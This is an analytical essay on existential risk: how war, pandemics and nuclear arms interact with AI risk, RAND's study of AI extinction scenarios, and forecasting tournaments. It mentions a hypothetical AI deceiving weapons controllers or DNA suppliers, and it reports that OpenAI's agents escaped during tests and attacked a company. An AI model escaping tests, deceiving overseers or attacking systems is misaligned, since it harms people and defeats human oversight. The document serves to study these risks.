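Together, the two studies suggest that AI currently helps much more with planning and design than with laboratory work. A group that already has a skilled technician but nobody who can design a pathogen may therefore gain more from AI than a complete beginner. No participant in either study was asked to plan or carry out a real attack, so the fourfold difference in accuracy doesn't imply a fourfold difference in risk.

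### How war could make AI more dangerous

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that a war between great powers, or just a worsening of their relations, would make it harder for countries and AI laboratories to cooperate and might speed up the race between them. Severe climate change might have a similar effect, because desperate people may be more willing to try a risky technology. These claims rest on argument rather than measurement, but there is a small example of a crisis damaging an agreement. Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. A crisis could also stop inspections under an agreement to limit AI.

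A war could also delay AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. A delay might give safety researchers more time, unless governments moved them to military work. The effect of a severe pandemic is just as uncertain. It might close chip factories and laboratories, or it might persuade governments to use untested AI in the search for a cure.

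An invented example shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose a great-power war has a 10% chance of happening, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8% without a war and 20% with one. The overall AI risk is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 20%, or 9.2%. Halving the chance of war lowers the AI risk to 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 20%, or 8.6%, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points. If 1% of such wars caused extinction directly, halving the chance of war would lower that risk by only 0.05 points. Most of the benefit of preventing war in this example would therefore come from its effect on AI risk.

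The table changes one assumption at a time and shows what halving the chance of war would then achieve.

| Changed assumption | Fall in AI risk (points) | Fall in direct extinction risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| War has a 30% chance | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| AI risk with war is 10% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| AI risk with war is 5%, because war delays AI | −0.15 (a rise) | 0.05 |
| 20% of wars cause extinction | 0.6 | 1.0 |

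In the fourth row, preventing wars slightly raises total existential risk. Whether preventing war raises or lowers the total depends on whether war mostly delays AI or mostly makes people careless with it. Even if prevention does raise the total, that would be a terrible reason to welcome a war that might kill millions.

The example also assumes that the war itself causes the extra AI risk. Hostile governments may be more likely both to fight and to race. If hostility rather than war accounted for half of the 12-point difference, halving the chance of war would lower AI risk by only 0.3 points. A treaty that made the governments less hostile could lower AI risk more than that, while a nuclear hotline might lower it less, because it could keep a war from becoming nuclear without ending the war or the race.

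Working directly on AI may still be a cheaper way to lower AI risk. In the original example, a 6.5% relative cut in AI risk is worth as much as halving the chance of war.

### Could AI cause extinction with these weapons?

In 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would want to, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

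The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions on each scenario, which the table summarises.

| Scenario | What the AI would have to do | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gain control of the weapons, or deceive the people who control them | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Design, make and spread them, then reach isolated survivors | Could not rule out extinction |
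| Deliberate heating of the planet | Organise the secret production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but unclear what AI would add |

The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads could not hit everyone directly or make all farmland radioactive. Even if an AI chose the targets that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The main obstacle to causing extinction with pathogens is the number of people who would survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI might get closer to 100% by combining pathogens, but it would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.

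Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

In all three scenarios, the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to keep running without them. The last would be hard today because people maintain the power stations and data centres that AI depends on. RAND concluded that none of the scenarios would lead to extinction by accident.

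The report also considered combinations of the three scenarios. For example, an AI could release a pathogen that killed fewer than 99% of people and then use nuclear weapons against places where survivors had gathered. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. These possibilities make the risk higher than it appears when each scenario is considered separately, but RAND did not estimate by how much.

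The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants but surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI in control could decide later whether to kill the rest of humanity, and could take as long as it liked. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligence would use only the three methods RAND studied.

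One commenter complained that this objection unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. But the objection still matters to anyone who uses the broader definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of control. RAND's study is useful evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone with known technologies, but it can't show that existential risk from AI is low. Vermeer himself thinks people could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

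He opposes halting AI because people would lose too many of its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

### Biodefence against a hostile AI

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which a hostile AI uses a pathogen. It might choose one because a small amount of material can do enormous damage, whereas an invasion by robots would require factories. Pandemic monitoring could therefore help against AI as well as disease, and DNA screening, masks and clean air would hinder such an AI just as they would hinder a terrorist.

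Suppose the total risk from AI is 10%, one-fifth of it involves a pathogen, and biodefence would stop a quarter of those attacks. Biodefence then lowers AI risk by 0.5 percentage points. If the AI would succeed another way in half the cases where biodefence stopped its pathogen, the reduction is 0.25 points.

Biodefence is likely to help most against an AI that is dangerous but not vastly more capable than people, because a superintelligence would probably be better than a terrorist at finding another method of attack, deceiving a DNA supplier or hiding until people were unprepared. Biodefence is unlikely to do much against an AI that gains power by persuasion or by controlling the economy.

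### Is work on other risks still worthwhile if AI is near?

Some people who work on AI risk believe that an aligned superintelligence would protect people from pathogens and nuclear war, while a misaligned one would destroy or disempower humanity even if people had already solved those problems. On this view, work on biological and nuclear risks matters mainly because it protects people until superintelligence arrives, or because it affects how people develop AI.

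The value of biodefence then depends heavily on whether and when AI ends the danger from engineered pandemics. Ord puts this risk at 3% over a century, or about 0.3% over the next ten years if it is spread evenly. If superintelligence arrives after ten years and ends the danger, permanently halving the biological risk now lowers the total by only 0.15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points if the danger lasts the whole century. If there is a 20% chance that the danger continues for the other 90 years, the expected reduction is about 0.42 points, almost three times what it would be if AI were certain to end the danger after ten years.

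A stronger version of this view is that AI is the only real existential risk, since biological or nuclear disasters would leave enough people to rebuild. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic causes civilisation to collapse this century, and one such collapse in ten is permanent. The existential risk from engineered pandemics would then be 0.5%, one-twentieth of Ord's estimate for AI. People who accept these numbers might conclude that about 95% of those working on existential risk should focus on AI.

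Supporters of this view often challenge others to describe, step by step, how a pathogen could kill everyone. Biosecurity experts may have good reason to refuse, because a convincing answer might help an attacker. Even sharing it privately is risky. If ten people know a dangerous secret and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%. The public evidence may therefore make biological risk look smaller than it is, but outsiders can't tell how much experts are leaving out. *Extinction of the human species* lists nuclear weapons and engineered biology among the threats that researchers take seriously, but leaves their likelihood uncertain.

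The other side argues that a nuclear war or pandemic could come before superintelligence, and that the survivors might later develop AI under worse governments. Nuclear and biological risks might also persist after advanced AI arrives, if aligned systems were too weak or too restricted to remove them. And people know more about how to reduce these risks, whereas nobody can yet measure how much a piece of alignment research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

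The best field for a person to work in also depends on their skills. An experienced virologist may achieve far more in vaccine development than as a beginner in machine learning. Even if AI work is 20 times as valuable for someone equally good at both, the virologist should choose vaccines if she would be more than 20 times as effective there.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that work on other risks can also make it safer to delay AI. So even someone who thinks AI is by far the largest danger may have good reason to support biodefence and arms control.

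### Does nuclear danger justify hurrying AI?

Nuclear risk can also lead people to want AI sooner. According to one argument, humanity can't live safely with nuclear weapons for long, because financial crises, climate disasters and political quarrels all make war more likely, and any war between nuclear powers may escalate. Growing trade and closer ties between countries seemed to reduce the danger from 1991 until the mid-2010s, but relations between the great powers then worsened within a decade. AGI might be a more reliable solution because it could propose better political arrangements and, since it isn't human, might not favour one nation over another.

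Supporters of this argument also point out that astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. If a civilisation destroyed itself in a nuclear war, nobody elsewhere would see anything, but an AI that replaced its makers could still spread across the galaxy. The lack of any sign might therefore suggest that nuclear war destroys more civilisations than AI does. But it could also mean that intelligent life is extremely rare, in which case it is very weak evidence about either risk.

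The usual reply is that AI is probably more dangerous than nuclear war, so another decade of nuclear risk is worth accepting if it allows more alignment research. At 0.38% a year, the chance of a war between the United States and Russia is about 3.7% over ten years. If 1% of such wars were existential, the decade would add about 0.04 percentage points of existential risk, and even slow progress on alignment could offset that. If half of them were existential, it would add about 1.9 points, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

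The argument for hurrying towards AGI also assumes that nuclear powers would accept an AGI's advice. They might suspect that it served the country that built it, and a faster race would give them more reason to sabotage the AGI or go to war. Critics suggest experimenting with better institutions, such as new voting methods and governments that consult prediction markets, though they admit these might come too late. AI less powerful than AGI could also help, for example by improving ways to produce food without sunlight after a nuclear war.

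## What evidence would show that these claims are wrong?

Engineers can test a new way of producing food long before a nuclear winter, but nobody can test its effect on existential risk in the same way. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no past rate to compare with a later one, and a severe enough failure would leave nobody to record it. A year without a catastrophe is also little evidence that a measure works, because most years would pass without one anyway.

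### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this is weaker evidence of a tiny yearly risk than it may seem. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.99<sup>81</sup>, or 44%. At 0.1%, it would have been 92%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be about 68% confident in the lower one. It would take about 254 years without a nuclear war to favour it by ten to one.

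It is even harder to tell whether a particular measure has helped. Suppose a new hotline cuts the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of twenty years without a war would then be 90%, compared with 82% if the hotline did nothing. Twenty years without a war would therefore be only weak evidence that the hotline worked, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to one.

Forecasters disagree about which past events to count. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most forecasters in its 2022 tournament on existential risk put the past rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some left out the Second World War as too unusual to be a guide. One team found that these choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

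Some participants used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, we can be 95% confident that its yearly rate is below 3/*n*. For 81 years without a nuclear war, that upper limit is 3.7% a year. At that rate, a nuclear war would be more likely than not within 19 years.

The launch of the first superintelligence would give even less evidence, because it is a single trial. A safe launch would be only 1.4 times as likely if the risk were 1% as if it were 30%.

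### The record that survivors see

The record may also be biased, because only survivors can read it. Imagine 1,000 copies of the world of 1945 in which any nuclear war kills everyone. If the yearly risk of war were 1%, people would still be alive today in about 443 of them. If it were 0.1%, they would be alive in about 922. Historians in every surviving world would find no nuclear war since 1945, whatever the risk had been. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow".

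Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the fact that only survivors can examine the record. On one view, survivors can't learn anything about the risk from the record, because they could not have found a different one. On another, being alive is evidence that the risk is low, because low risk makes survival more likely, so the odds stay at two to one.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, since many people would survive a nuclear war and could look back on it. Suppose a war would have left half as many people as there would be without one. Then 61% of the people looking back would find no nuclear war in their past if the yearly risk were 1%, and 96% would if it were 0.1%. Even on the first view, the absence of a nuclear war would favour the lower figure by about 1.6 to one.

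Researchers can avoid some of the bias by using records that don't depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon, for example, preserve a history of large impacts, including ones that would have ended human history if they had hit the Earth.

### What can stand in for a direct test

A trial of one step in a causal chain gives the best evidence, because the step can clearly fail the test. For example, a government can secretly order dangerous DNA from suppliers and count how many notice. People must still judge how much the step matters, but the trial can bring their views closer together. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Before the laboratory trial of AI and novices, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. That range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

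In a natural experiment, an unrelated event changes one condition while others stay much the same. For example, when the pandemic stopped New START's inspections, the United States and Russia both said they kept to the treaty's limits. This suggests that limits can hold for a time without inspections, but it is one case, and other things changed during those years.

A near miss shows that a disaster was possible, but not how likely it was. Suppose there have been ten nuclear near misses since 1945. The chance that at least one would lead to nuclear war was about 10% if each had a 1% chance of doing so, and about 40% if each had a 5% chance. The number of known near misses also depends on monitoring and disclosure. Governments keep some secret, and an AI company that watches its agents more closely may report more incidents even as the agents become safer.

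Scored short-range forecasts are even less useful, because they test the forecaster rather than the intervention. Conditional forecasts, such as the estimates for nuclear policies, address the right question, but people can check at most one side of the comparison. For example, in forecasts from May and June 2026 reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. Only one of these scenarios can happen, so nobody will be able to check whether rapid progress makes the risk five times as high.

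Formal models can show only what follows from their assumptions. Thorstad's model, for instance, shows that preventing extinction now is far more valuable if later risk is low, but it can't show that later risk will be low. Models are still useful for finding bad arguments, which are common when evidence is scarce.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Because the organisers couldn't score distant questions, some of which ran to 2100, they rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers to them, and they gave prizes for good explanations.

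According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall in population to fewer than 5,000. The table lists the extinction estimates by cause, with figures from the institute, Rose Hadshar and Bridget Williams.

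| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI | 3% (29 AI experts) | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% (13 nuclear experts) | 0.074% | 7 |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.01% (7 biological risk experts) | 0.012% | 84 |

The groups' estimates were much closer for nuclear catastrophe (8% and 4%) than for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

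People also disagree about which risk is larger. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord, who estimated existential risk, which includes more outcomes than extinction alone, thought engineered pandemics were 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone choosing between biodefence and arms control could reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimates they used.

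People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what to do. The two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differed eightfold, but both would have spent the largest share of an extra $10,000 on reducing it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither side materially changed the other's views. This is puzzling in theory. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a proof by Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions must agree. Real people, however, start from different assumptions. Karger and colleagues also suspect that participants sought evidence for their existing views, especially on distant questions where they would not face the embarrassment of being proved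 wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones.

The format may have been partly to blame. Participants mostly exchanged written comments with team members they didn't know, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' median is also a poor guide to what most virologists or AI researchers believe, because the experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who pay a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

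Even the wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities and most experts had already thought about the subject. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

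### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that, beginning before 2100, AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

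The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the public attention AI received after GPT-4's release rather than anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. No question could have done very much better, because people who expected a single answer to settle their argument would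 already have moved closer together.

OpenAI's agents have since escaped from tests and attacked another company. This is closer to the real demonstrations the sceptics asked for than any theoretical argument, though breaking into a company doesn't show that the agents could survive an attempt to shut them down. The worried group cared more about results in alignment research, so evidence that would change one group's views might not change the other's.

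Their disagreement was largely about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. If the sceptics are right about the date, institutions and defences have centuries to improve, and there is much less reason to put all our effort into aligning AI in the next few years.

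Adversarial collaborations can change minds on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest found it too complicated to say. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which people who disagree about what will happen by 2100 can't do.

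### What both groups got wrong

By mid-2025, AI had progressed much faster than either the superforecasters or the experts in the tournament expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines four AI results, three on standard tests and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

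Both groups overestimated progress in other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, though combining everyone's forecasts gave much more accurate results.

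These mistakes explain only a small part of the disagreement over extinction from AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who came to expect AGI by 2070 would therefore still be far less worried than the experts. Their main doubt was whether AI would kill everyone, and mathematics tests can't settle that question.

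Individual participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answer will be good evidence about how fast AI is advancing, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous it is.

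### A test for each claim

A claim about how to lower existential risk should rule out something people could observe before a catastrophe. For each claim, the table lists a suggested observation that would weaken it and one that would strengthen it.

| Claim | Would weaken it | Would strengthen it | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI ends the danger | Most AI becomes well aligned, but damage from AI-assisted attacks keeps rising | Over several generations of models, AI defenders fix software flaws before attackers use them | Neither. OpenAI's agents found real flaws in 2026, but used them to escape during tests |
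| Better decisions lower risk | Governments get accurate warnings and still do little | Countries act sooner or cheat less once they have good warnings and inspections | Both. Governments still underspend on pandemics, while the ozone treaty worked, though it was an easy case |
| Delay lowers total risk | Rivals catch up or chips accumulate during a pause, and safety work finds little | A pause uncovers serious faults that would otherwise have stayed in use | Some strengthening evidence. OpenAI's 11-day pause led to security repairs, but was too short to test the rest |
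| Measures in each domain work | Secret test orders for dangerous DNA get through, or drills deliver masks too late | Suppliers catch the test orders, and infections fall in buildings with cleaner air | Both, for single steps. Officers caught the false missile alert of 1979, but trials of cleaner air had mixed results |
| Biological and nuclear work matters mainly through AI | A pandemic or nuclear war could plausibly end civilisation for good without AI | Survivors could rebuild after the worst plausible disaster, and wars make AI developers more careless | Neither clearly. RAND found no plausible nuclear route to extinction, but could not rule out pathogens |

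The claim about aligned AI could also be wrong because AI might turn out to be aligned "by default", without any special effort. Rethink Priorities cites a 2020 estimate by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that put the chance of this at about 10%. If developers kept building stronger systems with ordinary methods, and searches for hidden goals kept finding none, that would suggest alignment research reduces risk less than its supporters thought.

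Forecasts give limited support to the last claim in the table. The median expert in the 2026 survey attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, but only about 30% if progress is slow. Even with rapid progress, that leaves about a third of the risk to other sources. These figures concern catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, so AI's share of existential risk could be much higher.

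Supporters can explain away almost any of these observations afterwards. If a pause achieves nothing, they can say it was too short, and if a drill fails, they can call for a bigger stockpile. It would be better to commit to predictions beforehand. For example, an AI company could publish the faults it expects to find during its next pause and the date by which it expects to fix them. If most of these predictions were wrong, people would have some reason to doubt that longer pauses would be worthwhile.

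### When protection backfires

A measure could work as intended, and so pass all these tests, but still raise total risk through a side effect. Suppose a safety technique cuts the risk from AI by one percentage point but makes AI so much more useful that superintelligence arrives a year sooner. If each year of research would also have cut the risk by one point, as McAleese guessed, losing that year cancels out the technique's benefit.

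Nielsen's example, training on human feedback, is the best-known case of safety work speeding up AI. But it may not have brought superintelligence much closer, because companies wanted obedient chatbots and might soon have found the method themselves. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how quickly companies adopt new safety techniques that make a product more useful with how quickly they adopt ones that don't.

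Protection can also encourage people to take risks. In the 1980s, researchers fitted some taxis in Munich with anti-lock brakes and compared them with otherwise identical taxis in the same fleet. The drivers with better brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as the others. Other safety equipment, such as seat belts, has saved many lives, so the extra risk-taking doesn't always cancel the benefit. A stockpile that halved the deaths from any laboratory accident would still save lives unless laboratories responded by at least doubling their dangerous work.

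Something similar may have happened with nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both tested them in May 1998, and a year later they fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Some scholars think Pakistan's leaders expected the bomb to protect them from full-scale Indian retaliation. Others point out that the countries had fought over Kashmir before they had nuclear weapons, and that this war stayed small.

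Defensive research can supply the weapon. In 2001, anthrax posted to American journalists and politicians killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before any trial. A later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, this is an unusually direct example of defensive research backfiring, and a reason to prefer masks and clean air to research that requires dangerous pathogens.

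There is also good evidence that warnings can spread dangerous ideas. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a programme, though it never produced a working weapon. Warnings about AI may have had a similar effect. In 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, with doing more than anyone to speed up AGI, partly by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind raise money.

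The most feared backfires from better decision-making and long pauses, such as coups planned with forecasting tools and secret military AI projects, are still mainly predictions. The closest precedent is the secret growth of the Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 treaty.

Secrecy about dangerous ideas also makes risk estimates harder to check. The organisers of the 2022 tournament kept the questions about extinction from pathogens out of the main discussion because written arguments might have helped an attacker. Williams explains that participants gave only numbers, in surveys before and after the tournament. Outsiders therefore can't see why the experts' estimate was 84 times the superforecasters', or which group had better reasons.
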